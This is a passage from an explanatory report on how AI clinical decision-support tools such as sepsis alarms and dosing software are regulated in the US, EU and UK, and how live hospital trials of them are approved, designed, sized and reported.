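The FDA can demand evidence for a decision support tool only if the tool is legally a medical device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some of this software out of the definition. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's reading of that law. Software escapes only if it meets all four of these criteria:

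1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a stream of readings from a glucose monitor.
2. It works on medical information, such as a laboratory result in the patient's record or a published guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

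Software that advises patients or their carers always fails the third criterion. The line between information and a pattern is less clear. A single laboratory glucose result is information and a continuous glucose monitor's readings are a pattern, but the FDA acknowledges a continuum between them.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing their data and method in plain language, reporting how they validated the software, and telling the user when an input is missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check its reasoning. The agency also says that haste increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. For example, the FDA does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart problem from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood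 test, but it would regulate the same software if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours.

The agency revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and made two notable changes. The 2022 version had treated software as a device if it gave one specific answer instead of a list of options, according to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements. Software may therefore recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The agency could reverse this enforcement policy without Congress. National Law Review notes that the guidance does not explain how the FDA will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one.

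In the other change, the FDA moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, as Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* explains. It reissued the guidance on 29 January to remove some leftover references. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that more software can now avoid being a device, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sees no fundamental deregulatory shift. Covington is right about urgent tools, because software has to meet all four criteria to avoid being a device, and an urgent tool that no longer fails the third still fails the fourth.

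### Where the two sepsis tools fall

The sepsis alarm is clearly a device under the FDA's guidance, which includes software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and alerts staff. The guidance does not list the dosing tool, but some of its examples are similar.

| Software | How the FDA treats it |
|---|---|
| Uses a radiologist's score to decide whether a suspected stroke patient should start a particular drug | Device |
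| Recommends an antidote for patients at high risk of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug | Device |
| Watches hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs that a patient is getting worse | Device |
| Suggests several intravenous fluids after a hospital patient's daily blood test | Not a device, if clinicians can review the basis |

The AI Clinician resembles the first two examples much more than the last. It recommends a specific treatment, one dose of fluid and one of vasopressor, for an urgent decision about a patient who may be close to death. The new leniency towards single recommendations would not help, because it covers only software that meets the other criteria. Several doses may also be reasonable for the same patient, as the experts in Sivaraman and colleagues' study found in some complex cases. Listing several doses might satisfy the third criterion, but the decision would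 still be urgent. A version that read blood pressure minute by minute would probably fail the first criterion too.

Both versions are therefore almost certainly devices. Device status has not guaranteed FDA review, since many hospitals have used sepsis alarms that the agency never examined.

### Why clearance rarely requires a trial

A company can take a device to the US market by three main routes.

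| Route | Kind of device | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Similar to one already on the market | The new device is substantially equivalent to the older one, known as the predicate |
| De Novo classification | New, with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval | Highest risk | The same assurance, usually with clinical studies |

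Most AI devices take the first route. The FDA can ask for clinical data under a 510(k), but it mainly considers how the new device compares with the old one. Suppose the first sepsis alarm on the market caught 80% of cases in stored records, and a rival catches 82% in a similar test. The rival's maker can argue that its alarm is at least as good. If the first alarm was cleared without evidence that it saved lives, the second can be too, and so can a third that names the second as its predicate.

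The De Novo route provides the first device in such a chain. In 2024 the FDA used this route to authorise Sepsis ImmunoScore, Prenosis's tool for estimating a patient's risk of sepsis. Developers of similar tools can now name ImmunoScore as a predicate.

This can happen without any company misleading anyone. The FDA reviews a device for its intended use, and the intended use of an alarm may be only to identify patients who might have sepsis. Stored records can support a claim that it does this, though errors in their labels and times limit that support. A claim that the alarm reduces deaths would need different evidence, but a company can sell the alarm without making that claim.

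In January 2026 the FDA also withdrew *Software as a Medical Device: Clinical Evaluation*, 2017 guidance it had adopted from an international group of regulators. The document divided the evidence for software into three parts. For a sepsis alarm, developers would show that the score is related to sepsis, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it gives accurate results in the intended patients. The withdrawal took away a general account of what clinical evidence for software should contain, but it did not remove a requirement for trials, because the guidance was not binding and companies could use existing data for the third part. The decision support guidance the FDA reissued on 29 January still lists the withdrawn document among its existing policies.

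Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted how many AI devices on the FDA's list had been through a prospective trial. Lunde searched two public databases for trials and papers matching the devices cleared or approved by 5 December 2025.

| | Number of devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared or approved | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
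| Linked to a trial with posted results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Linked to a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient outcomes such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Of the studies, 62% were observational, many had small and uniform groups of patients, and they often excluded vulnerable people. Lunde blames the predicate system, poor financial incentives and the difficulty of running trials across several hospitals. Other countries often treat FDA clearance as sufficient, so devices can reach poorer countries without anyone testing them on patients there.

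These figures probably make the gap look somewhat wider than it is. A search of registries can miss a trial whose entry doesn't name the product. Many AI devices are also used for modest tasks, such as sharpening a scan or measuring an organ, and nobody would expect a trial that counts deaths for those. But even if the search had missed nine out of ten outcome studies, only about 30 devices, or roughly 2%, would have had one.

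### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The rules above apply to all kinds of software. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as a language model that reads a patient's notes and recommends treatment. The agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence companies will need in future applications. Formal policy may be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

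MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a borderline case, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. Its users talk to a language model, but a fixed protocol determines the result.

The paper proposes rating each function by how independently the software acts and how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Independence ranges from giving information that doesn't push the user towards any action, to giving information that directs action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting without supervision.

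One of the two can be high while the other is low. Advice on whether someone with chest pain should go to an emergency department is only information, but it rates high because a mistake could be fatal. Software that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rate lower than software that independently started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the advice less directive. Sending everyone to hospital also counts as harmful, so a company can't make its product look safe by having it always recommend urgent care.

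A language model that warned nurses about sepsis would direct their actions, and a missed case could be fatal. A model that recommended vasopressor doses would fall in roughly the same part of the grid. If that model entered the order itself for a doctor to approve, it would rank higher on the first axis.

### Benchmarks, then clinical confirmation

The FDA compares its proposed approach to the way doctors qualify. Developers can't test a language model on every question someone might ask it, just as examiners don't test a doctor on every case that might come up. Developers would therefore first give the device standard tests and then assess its abilities in more realistic conditions.

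The standard tests are called benchmarks, and Innolitics lists ten areas for them. Three concern safety, including recognising an emergency and expressing uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, including adjusting a dose for weight and kidney function and noticing implausible values. Two concern consistency, across different groups of patients and when someone repeats or rewords a question. The tenth applies to software that carries out tasks with other programs. Companies would test the finished product as users will encounter it, not just the language model inside. They would fix the pass mark in advance and have independent experts judge the answers, though an independent language model could do some of the judging.

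Public benchmarks have known weaknesses. The questions may have been in the model's training data, or most models may already score near the top. The FDA also accepts that benchmarking may not fully establish how a device performs in real use, and Bean and colleagues' experiment showed this limitation. The paper therefore adds a second stage, clinical confirmation, which can take five forms.

| Form | What happens | Can the output affect a real patient? |
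|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients, with some synthetic cases where data are scarce | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device goes through a silent trial | No |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors present cases to it | No |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge its output on real cases | Not through the judging itself |
| Prospective study | Researchers follow patients during actual use, sometimes with randomisation | Yes |

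Innolitics describes the five forms as increasing in rigour and patient exposure, but the order is only approximate. Tests with actors involve no patients, while shadow deployment uses patients' live data. The forms also test different things, since actors can reveal problems in conversation that stored records can't. But a trained actor is less likely to leave out symptoms than the ordinary people in Bean and colleagues' study.

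The agency writes that clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case". Higher-risk functions would need more evidence, but Covington notes that the paper does not specify which tests go with each position on the grid. It is also unclear how the grid fits the existing device classes.

If testing stopped at the fourth form, a device could reach patients before anyone had measured what clinicians do with its advice. That might be acceptable for a drug reference tool, but it would be a serious omission for a language model that recommends vasopressor doses, because doctors using the model may do better or worse than it does alone.

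When a question has no single right answer, the FDA suggests judging the device against the consensus of a panel of clinicians or against a median clinician. But a device that matches the median clinician might still not help a clinician, because both could make the same mistakes.

### Could monitoring replace some of the early evidence?

The paper also asks whether the agency should accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies might repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians review samples of real output, and watch for drift, a gradual change in performance.

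Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours requiring less evidence before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. It says monitoring covers the version people are using and can catch failures nobody predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical that this exchange will happen. Earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to fill some gaps in the early evidence, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz adds that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers.

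How well monitoring works depends on how much reviewers can read. Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 consultations, hospitals use it for 50,000 consultations a month, and reviewers check 200 of those consultations at random each month. They would have an 18% chance of seeing a dangerous answer in any given month. On average, they would take five months to find the first one, and by then the model would have given about 250 dangerous answers. Checking the riskiest consultations first would shorten the wait.

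A trial before release is not good at finding rare errors either. A trial of 500 consultations would have only a 39% chance of including one of these answers. Rare errors are therefore a good reason to monitor every device, whatever its developers did beforehand. Monitoring is much weaker at showing benefit, because that requires a comparison with similar patients treated without the device, which is no longer possible once every hospital is using it. The exchange would be easier to defend if the FDA required companies to release the device to hospitals in a random order and compare those that had it with those still waiting.

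The agency is already trying a related approach in its TEMPO pilot, in which companies gather real-world data on some digital health devices before those devices have marketing authorisation.

### What the comments asked for

*GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight. That principle has wide support, and most of the disagreement is about how to apply it and who should do the work.

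The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but argues that companies can't yet tell where a product belongs on them. It fears that sharp boundaries would let a small difference in wording bring a much heavier burden, and that companies would design products to avoid it. It also objects to treating software as riskier merely because patients use it, and would rather test specific tasks than general "competency". On silent trials, it wants the FDA to give examples of when shadow deployment would be enough to support a review. Such examples would be useful if they distinguished a tool's accuracy from its effect on care.

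*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their products. They have a good case on design, since a hospital usually can't inspect the model or its training data. But some failures are local, and a distant developer could easily have missed the file-format fault that disabled the Toronto kidney model. *FDA Perspective on the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), an article in the medical journal JAMA, accordingly makes repeated local monitoring central.

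Somebody has to pay for that monitoring, and the groups involved disagree about who should do it. MedTech Dive reported that in an earlier consultation on AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after release, medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, and manufacturers opposed universal requirements. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight* reports that the American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to concentrate on higher-risk devices and warned that hospitals face infrastructure and resource barriers. If each group leaves the work to another, accepting weaker evidence before release will not lead to better evidence afterward.

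Some lawyers also question the comparison with medical training. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. American states license doctors, and the FDA regulates products. The agency's paper does not address whether its ideas fit within existing law.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation for every device. The manufacturer collects clinical data, assesses them, and justifies how much evidence is enough. The data can come from published studies or from an equivalent device, so an evaluation does not always include a new study in patients, called a clinical investigation. Article 61 requires a clinical investigation for implants and for Class III devices, the highest-risk class, with exceptions such as modified versions of a device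 the same company already sells.

The EU rule puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, depending on the harm that a wrong decision could do. The software is in Class IIb if the decision could cause a serious decline in health, and in Class III if it could cause death or irreversible decline. (These classes differ from the American ones.) Read literally, the rule puts both sepsis tools in Class III, but EU guidance also considers how directly the software determines care. Under that guidance, the dosing tool would still be in Class III, but an alarm that prompts a nurse to examine the patient could be in Class IIb. A company would then need a clinical investigation for the dosing tool, unless an exception applied, but might be able to sell the alarm without one.

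From Class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the manufacturer's evidence. Where the law requires a clinical investigation, the study must show that the device is safe, performs as intended and delivers the benefit the manufacturer claims. It does not have to be randomised or measure deaths. If a company claimed only that its software restores blood pressure faster, it could measure blood pressure, although an improvement there does not guarantee better survival.

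The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, and adds duties for that software. Developers must manage risks, use suitable and representative data, keep technical records, design the system so that people can oversee it, and state how accurate it is. Hospitals must keep the system's logs and assign competent staff to oversee it. None of these duties requires a trial in patients, so the requirement for clinical evidence still comes from device law.

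The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, part of a package called the digital omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, which include software for triaging emergency patients, the amendments moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Commission also proposed a revision of device law in December 2025. It would simplify the classification of software and take medical devices out of the part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties apply directly, which would leave device law as the main safeguard.

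### The United Kingdom

Great Britain did not adopt the 2017 EU regulation. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older EU directives, written when little software gave advice about individual patients. Manufacturers still need a clinical evaluation, but much decision support falls into Class I, where the manufacturer itself declares that the product meets the rules. A sepsis alarm that needs a notified body's approval in Paris could therefore need only the manufacturer's declaration in London. Great Britain also accepts products that carry the EU's CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows the EU regulation.

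The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices in Britain, plans to move more software into higher risk classes. Since June 2025, it has applied stricter rules on how manufacturers monitor devices after sale. It also runs a programme called AI Airlock, in which companies and regulators work through the evidence for new AI products together. In 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care.

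The agency has not yet decided how to regulate generative AI. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that in October 2026 British and American regulators were still discussing how to develop more suitable frameworks. For now, a language model that meets the British definition of a medical device falls under the same rules as other software.

### Tools that hospitals build for themselves

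Many of the tools in the silent trials above, including Stanford's and Michigan's, came from hospitals rather than companies. Device law fits such tools poorly because its main checks happen when a manufacturer brings a product to market, and these hospitals were not selling their tools.

In the United States, whether software is a medical device depends on what it is for, regardless of who wrote it. A sepsis alarm built by a hospital therefore fits the definition just as a commercial one does. But the FDA does not generally treat doctors as manufacturers when they write software solely for their own practice. It is much less clear whether that reasoning extends to a health system with thousands of staff and a dozen hospitals.

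In 2026, Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, proposed that Congress create a specific framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These models would be regulated, but not as commercial devices. Three experts whom RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

There are good reasons to treat these tools differently. A hospital that uses its own software can test it silently on the patients it will serve, correct faults in the data connection and switch it off the same day. A company that sells to 500 hospitals can do this only with the help of each one. Requiring an FDA application for every revision could also discourage hospitals from fixing tools that have started to go wrong.

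But a hospital that builds, tests and approves its own tool has no outsider to question a disappointing result. It also has data from fewer patients, which is why Michigan's silent trial could not show whether accuracy had fallen. Local testing becomes less relevant once a hospital shares its software with another. A workable framework would therefore need an outside check on the evidence and a threshold of wider use beyond which the hospital is regulated like any other manufacturer.

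EU law already draws a line of this kind. Under Article 5 of the Medical Device Regulation, a hospital can make and use its own device without a CE mark if it meets several conditions. It must:

- satisfy the general safety and performance requirements
- have a suitable quality management system
- justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs
- review its experience of clinical use and correct any problems
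- keep the device within the same legal entity and not produce it on an industrial scale.

The condition about equivalent products could be hard for a sepsis alarm to meet. A hospital could argue that commercial alarms don't meet its patients' needs because its own alarm is more accurate for them, but it would need local test results to support this. The exemption does not itself require a prospective trial.

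In Great Britain, a device that a hospital makes and uses only on its own patients has generally been exempt from the main rules. The MHRA has been reconsidering that exemption, and Citeline's *A Brave New World* mentions a survey in which the agency asked how to align it with the rest of its policy. Until the rules change, a hospital that wants to use its own dosing tool will answer mainly to its own managers and clinical safety staff, and to an ethics committee if it treats the work as research.

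## How a live trial in a hospital is approved, designed and reported

Suppose a group of hospitals has run the dosing version of the sepsis tool silently, fixed the faults it found, and now wants doctors to see the recommended doses. An ethics committee has to approve the study first. In most countries a device regulator also takes part in the decision, and the hospitals must do their own checks.

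### Research or quality improvement

Hospitals routinely change their software without consulting an ethics committee, but they must consult one when the change is part of research, which US federal rules define as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. According to the MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for American ethics committees, a project to improve local processes usually isn't research, but it may be if the hospital intends to apply the lessons more widely. UT Southwestern (2024), a medical centre in Dallas, lists narrow cases in which its staff need no approval, such as a project limited to one department's workflow.

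Labelling a project quality improvement reveals little about the danger to patients. A hospital could switch on the dosing tool in every unit, call it quality improvement, and expose patients to the same doses as a trial would. In the United States, the label would not settle whether the project needs review, because the FDA's rules for medical device studies apply separately. UMass Lowell's *IRB Guidance* points out that even a study with minimal risk can involve an investigational device. Removing patients' names does not avoid review either. NIH's *Research Involving Super Intelligence* (the title uses the US government's new term for AI) explains that the FDA's rules do not distinguish between identifiable and de-identified data.

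American ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), assess whether a study carries more than minimal risk, meaning more than people ordinarily meet in daily life or routine examinations. If it does, the MRCT Center calls for review by the full board. For a tool in live use, the board should ask who reviews each output before it affects a patient, and whether the model can change during the study. Eto, Miller and Lifson (2026) propose basing the level of review on a project's maturity and its potential effect on people, so a replay of old records would get a lighter review than a bedside trial.

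### Permission to test an unapproved device

An investigational device exemption (IDE) lets researchers use a device in a study before the FDA has allowed it onto the market. The rules, in the eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980, amended many times since), are stricter for a significant risk device. Such a device could seriously harm a participant and is, for example, implanted, used to sustain life, or of substantial importance in treating disease. Stanford University's *Medical Devices* stresses that whether a device counts as significant risk depends on how the study will use it, not on the device alone.

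The dosing tool would almost certainly be a significant risk device in a trial where doctors could follow its advice. The sponsor, the organisation that starts the trial, would have to apply to the FDA for an IDE. The trial could begin 30 days after the FDA received the application, unless the agency objected. An alarm that only prompts a nurse to examine the patient might not need this application. For a device without significant risk, the sponsor needs the IRB's approval and must follow a shorter set of rules, which still include consent and monitoring. If the IRB decides that the risk is significant, the sponsor has five working days to tell the FDA, according to the University of Arizona's *Abbreviated IDE Requirements* (2021). A trial of an alarm that the FDA has already cleared, used as its label describes, generally needs no IDE.

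An IDE application must report all earlier testing and list every relevant publication, whether favourable or not. Anyone applying to run an American trial of the AI Clinician would therefore have to submit Jeter and colleagues' criticisms along with the original score. The simulated results only have to help justify the trial.

In Britain, the medicines regulator does not require researchers to notify it of a study that only runs software on existing records (MHRA, 2025). Once the output informs a patient's care, a study of unapproved device software is normally a clinical investigation, and the agency must have a chance to object. Software intended to influence a dose is likely to be a device. Researchers may need to notify the agency of even a silent trial, because the agency says that software can have a medical purpose when nobody acts on its output. As of November 2025, the MHRA had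 not yet written the part of its guidance on devices that hospitals make for themselves.

The MHRA has 60 days to decide on a trial in Great Britain. The 60 days keep running while a sponsor answers questions, and the agency can object if documents arrive too late to assess (MHRA, 2026). Researchers can seek the ethics committee's opinion before or during this period, according to the MHRA's *Guidance for clinical investigators*. The AI and Digital Regulations Service estimates in *Determining whether a clinical investigation is needed for medical devices* that approval from the Health Research Authority, which oversees research in the English health service, adds about 40 days if it does not overlap with the MHRA's review.

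The EU's Medical Device Regulation, reproduced in Advisera's *Full text of EU MDR (Medical Device Regulation)*, requires authorisation from each member state where the trial takes place. A trial cannot go ahead in a country where an ethics committee has issued a negative opinion that is valid nationwide, and the expected benefits to participants or public health must justify the risks throughout the trial. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) explains how these rules fit with the AI Act. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the document treats such trials as testing in real-world conditions, so a manufacturer can run one before meeting all the Act's duties.

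### Consent when the patient is too ill to ask

Many patients with septic shock are confused or sedated, and treatment can't wait. Researchers can ask a relative or legal representative for consent, but sometimes nobody is available in time.

American law allows an exception to informed consent for emergency research. The condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patient must stand to benefit directly. Researchers must also consult the community beforehand and set up an independent committee to monitor the data. The sponsor must file a separate investigational device exemption (IDE) application and wait for the FDA's written authorisation, even if the FDA has not responded within 30 days. Article 68 of the EU regulation allows a similar exception, but only for trials that add minimal risk and burden compared with standard treatment.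 In England and Wales, when a patient cannot consent, researchers normally consult someone close to them. In an emergency, researchers can instead seek the agreement of a doctor who is not involved in the study, or follow a procedure that the ethics committee has approved.

Whether a dosing trial meets these conditions depends largely on how far the tool's advice departs from ordinary care. Randomisation is easiest to defend when experts are uncertain which treatment is better (equipoise). *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that recent trials support equipoise between giving more and less fluid early in sepsis. Investigators could reasonably argue that a trial adds little risk if it keeps the tool's advice within the range doctors already use. That argument would be much weaker if the tool could recommend doses outside the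 range, although investigators would then learn more about the tool's most distinctive advice.

*Transforming sepsis management* notes that running the software silently for the control group would bring back the problem of hidden advice. With a dosing tool, the team can avoid this by saving the control patients' data and calculating the recommendations after those patients have left hospital.

Clinicians may have to consent as well as patients, since the trial studies the clinicians' decisions. The Kenyan trial described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* sought consent from both. Of 10,913 eligible patients, 322 (3%) declined, and the researchers excluded another 570 because their clinicians had not consented.

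Privacy law still applies to a trial's data after patients agree to take part. American hospitals need the patient's authorisation, or a formal waiver, to use identifiable health records for research. European and British law requires a legal basis for processing the data, which need not be consent, and a written assessment of the privacy risks if they are likely to be high. The MRCT Center also advises telling participants if developers may keep the data of people who withdraw and use it to improve the algorithm.

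### The hospital's safety review and the stopping rules

An ethics committee may know little about how a ward's monitors feed its record system. In England a national standard, DCB0160, has required hospitals to have a clinical safety officer review new health software and keep a log of its hazards. For the dosing tool, the log might include an old blood-pressure reading, a wrong body weight, and a recommendation that stays on the screen after the patient's condition has changed. Each hazard needs a remedy. For example, the software could withhold its advice if the last reading is more than 15 minutes old, and someone on every shift should be able to switch it off. The MHRA strongly supports local technical reviews, even of studies it doesn't need to know about.

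The trial team also decides in advance when to pause or stop the trial. Some rules concern single events, such as pausing the trial if a software fault leads to an overdose. Others depend on comparing deaths between the groups. An independent data monitoring board of clinicians and statisticians makes this comparison. The board sees the results as they accumulate, but the people running the trial do not.

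Testing the data repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. If the tool has no effect and the board tests for a difference five times, each time at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding one. Many boards therefore stop early for benefit only if the evidence is much stronger, for example if a difference that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 1,000 trials. They may stop for harm on weaker evidence, because patients could die if the trial continues.

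### Choosing a design

| Design | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Small early study: a few doctors use the tool under close supervision | First use of the dosing tool | Too few patients to measure benefit |
| Before-and-after comparison | The hospital has to switch the tool on everywhere at once | Anything else that changed could explain the result |
| Randomising patients | Doctors can't easily apply the advice to other patients | Doctors may learn from the tool and treat both groups differently |
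| Randomising clinicians or wards | The tool changes habits or involves a whole team | Needs more patients |
| Stepped roll-out: wards start using the tool in random order | The tool seems safe and the hospital wants it everywhere | Changes over time can look like effects of the tool |

The dosing tool should begin with a small study, which can show whether the advice arrives in time, whether doctors understand it, and how often they reject it. A small study can't establish that the tool is safe in general, because even if none of 30 patients suffers serious harm from it, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 10%. Studies of this kind are scarce. *Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 recent papers on bringing AI decision support into practice. Only three tested whether it was feasible, while 22 asked clinicians and others for their views.

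A before-and-after comparison is cheap to run, but deaths may fall because of a mild flu season or a new consultant rather than the software. Hospitals also tend to introduce a sepsis tool after a bad year, and the next year would probably have been better even without it.

Randomising patients avoids this problem but allows contamination, in which the tool affects patients who are supposed to be treated without it. After seeing the AI Clinician's advice for 20 patients, a doctor may notice that it generally favours less fluid and earlier vasopressors, and start treating all their patients that way. The two groups' treatment then becomes more alike, so the trial underestimates the tool's effect.

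Randomising clinicians worked in Kenya because most patients saw only one clinician per visit, but the researchers still excluded 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both groups. Patients in intensive care see different doctors on every shift, so the same exclusion would remove nearly all of them. Randomising whole units would make more sense there.

In a stepped roll-out of 12 units, two might switch on the tool each month, in random order, until all 12 have it. During the roll-out, researchers can compare units with and without the tool, but they have to adjust for changes over time. The design suits an alarm that a hospital has already decided to adopt, but it is a poor choice for an untested dosing tool, because every unit ends up using the tool unless the monitoring board intervenes.

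### How many patients

Suppose 20% of patients with septic shock die under usual care, and the hospitals want to be able to detect a fall to 18%. They accept a 5% chance of a false positive if the tool does nothing, and they want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the fall is real. If they randomise patients, the number needed in each arm is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.20 − 0.18)² ≈ 6,000

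The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares the difference in death rates, overestimating that difference makes the trial far too small. The AI Clinician's score on old records implied, very roughly, a fall in the death rate from 22% to 8%. A trial designed to detect that fall would need about 100 patients per arm, but would have only about a 6% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 18%.

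Randomising groups requires more patients, because people treated in the same unit share staff and habits, so their outcomes are slightly alike. The intra-group correlation measures this likeness. With 100 patients in each group and a correlation of 0.01, the number of patients has to rise by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.01 = 1.99

Each arm now needs about 12,000 patients, in 120 groups. Following fewer groups for longer is a poor substitute because, at this correlation, no group can provide more information than 100 unrelated patients would, however many it treats. A trial with 60 or fewer groups per arm would so never reach 80% power. Imperial's planned bedside study of the AI Clinician, with 64 participants, was far too small to measure survival.

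Contamination can increase the required sample size even more. If half the benefit spreads to the control patients, their mortality falls to 19%, and the trial needs about 24,000 patients per arm to detect the remaining difference. With these figures, randomising patients requires fewer people than randomising groups only if contamination reduces the measured effect by less than about 30%. A small early study could help researchers estimate this reduction by checking whether doctors who have used the tool change how they treat patients without it.

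### When the model changes midway

The Kenyan trial enrolled its patients in less than three months. A trial with 24,000 septic patients could take years, and by then the developers will probably want to replace the model.

The simplest approach is to freeze the AI tool for the duration of the trial. If the team expects to change it, US rules require the investigational plan to describe the changes. A significant change in design needs the FDA's approval first. The sponsor can make a smaller change in response to what the trial reveals if it notifies the agency within five working days. Correcting a label on the screen would probably count as a smaller change, but retraining the dosing rule probably would not, because it could change the dose for any patient. In the EU, a sponsor must notify the authorities of a substantial change and normally wait at least 38 days before making it. The MRCT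 Center recommends agreeing in advance which changes will trigger a new ethics review, and being ready to return to an acceptable earlier version if performance drifts.

Updating the tool during a trial also makes the result harder to interpret. Suppose the first version has no effect, the second cuts deaths from 20% to 16%, and each is used for half the patients in the tool's arm. The overall result will be a fall to 18%, which is not true of either version. If randomisation continued throughout, researchers can still compare each version fairly with the control patients treated in the same months, though with half as many patients. They can't fairly compare the two versions with each other, because other things may have changed between the two periods. In a stepped roll-out, few wards are still without the tool when a late update arrives, so there are few control patients to compare the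 new version with.

Researchers who expect frequent updates can test the updating process along with the tool. They would specify in the protocol who may change the model, what tests each new version must pass on stored records, and when staff must restore the old version. A good result would then be evidence for the tool and those rules together, but not for any later version that skipped the tests.

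### What the published report must contain

Three checklists cover most live studies of decision support. DECIDE-AI has 27 items and is for small early studies. Vasey led its development, which involved 151 experts from 18 countries. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol that researchers write before a randomised trial, and CONSORT-AI covers the report they write afterwards. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published CONSORT-AI in 2020 in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, alongside SPIRIT-AI.

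All three ask for information that a report of a record replay can leave out.

| Topic | Report of a record replay | Report of a live trial of the dosing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version tested | The version doctors used, with any changes during the study |
| Poor inputs | How researchers filled or removed gaps in stored data | What happened at the bedside when a reading was missing or implausible |
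| Human interaction | Nothing, since no clinician took part | What skills users needed and how the advice contributed to the dose |
| Errors | An overall score may be enough | Which recommendations were wrong and how researchers found them, or why they did not look |

The first and third rows matter most for interpreting a disappointing trial. If deaths did not fall, the tool's advice may have been bad, or doctors may have ignored good advice. DECIDE-AI therefore has researchers report how often users followed the advice and whether their use of the tool changed with practice. SPIRIT-AI has researchers state before the trial which errors they will count, so that they can't decide this after seeing the results.

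The general checklists that the AI versions build on have since changed. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) has 30 items, seven of them new, and a section on open science. The *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* (2025) updates the checklist for protocols, which now has 34 items and puts more emphasis on harms, describing the intervention and involving patients, according to NDORMS, an Oxford University department. The 2020 AI items were written for the older checklists, so researchers have to fit them to the new ones.

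Those items also predate today's language models, for which a version number is not enough. Two hospitals can use the same model and get different dose recommendations for the same patient because they gave it different instructions or different guidelines to search. A useful trial report would give the model's name and version, its instructions and settings, and the documents it could search.

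## What live trials found, set beside the earlier results

Few tools have both a published early test and a live trial. In the cases below, accuracy and the quality of clinicians' work mostly held up in live use, but researchers rarely showed that patients did better, and several trials were too small to tell.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

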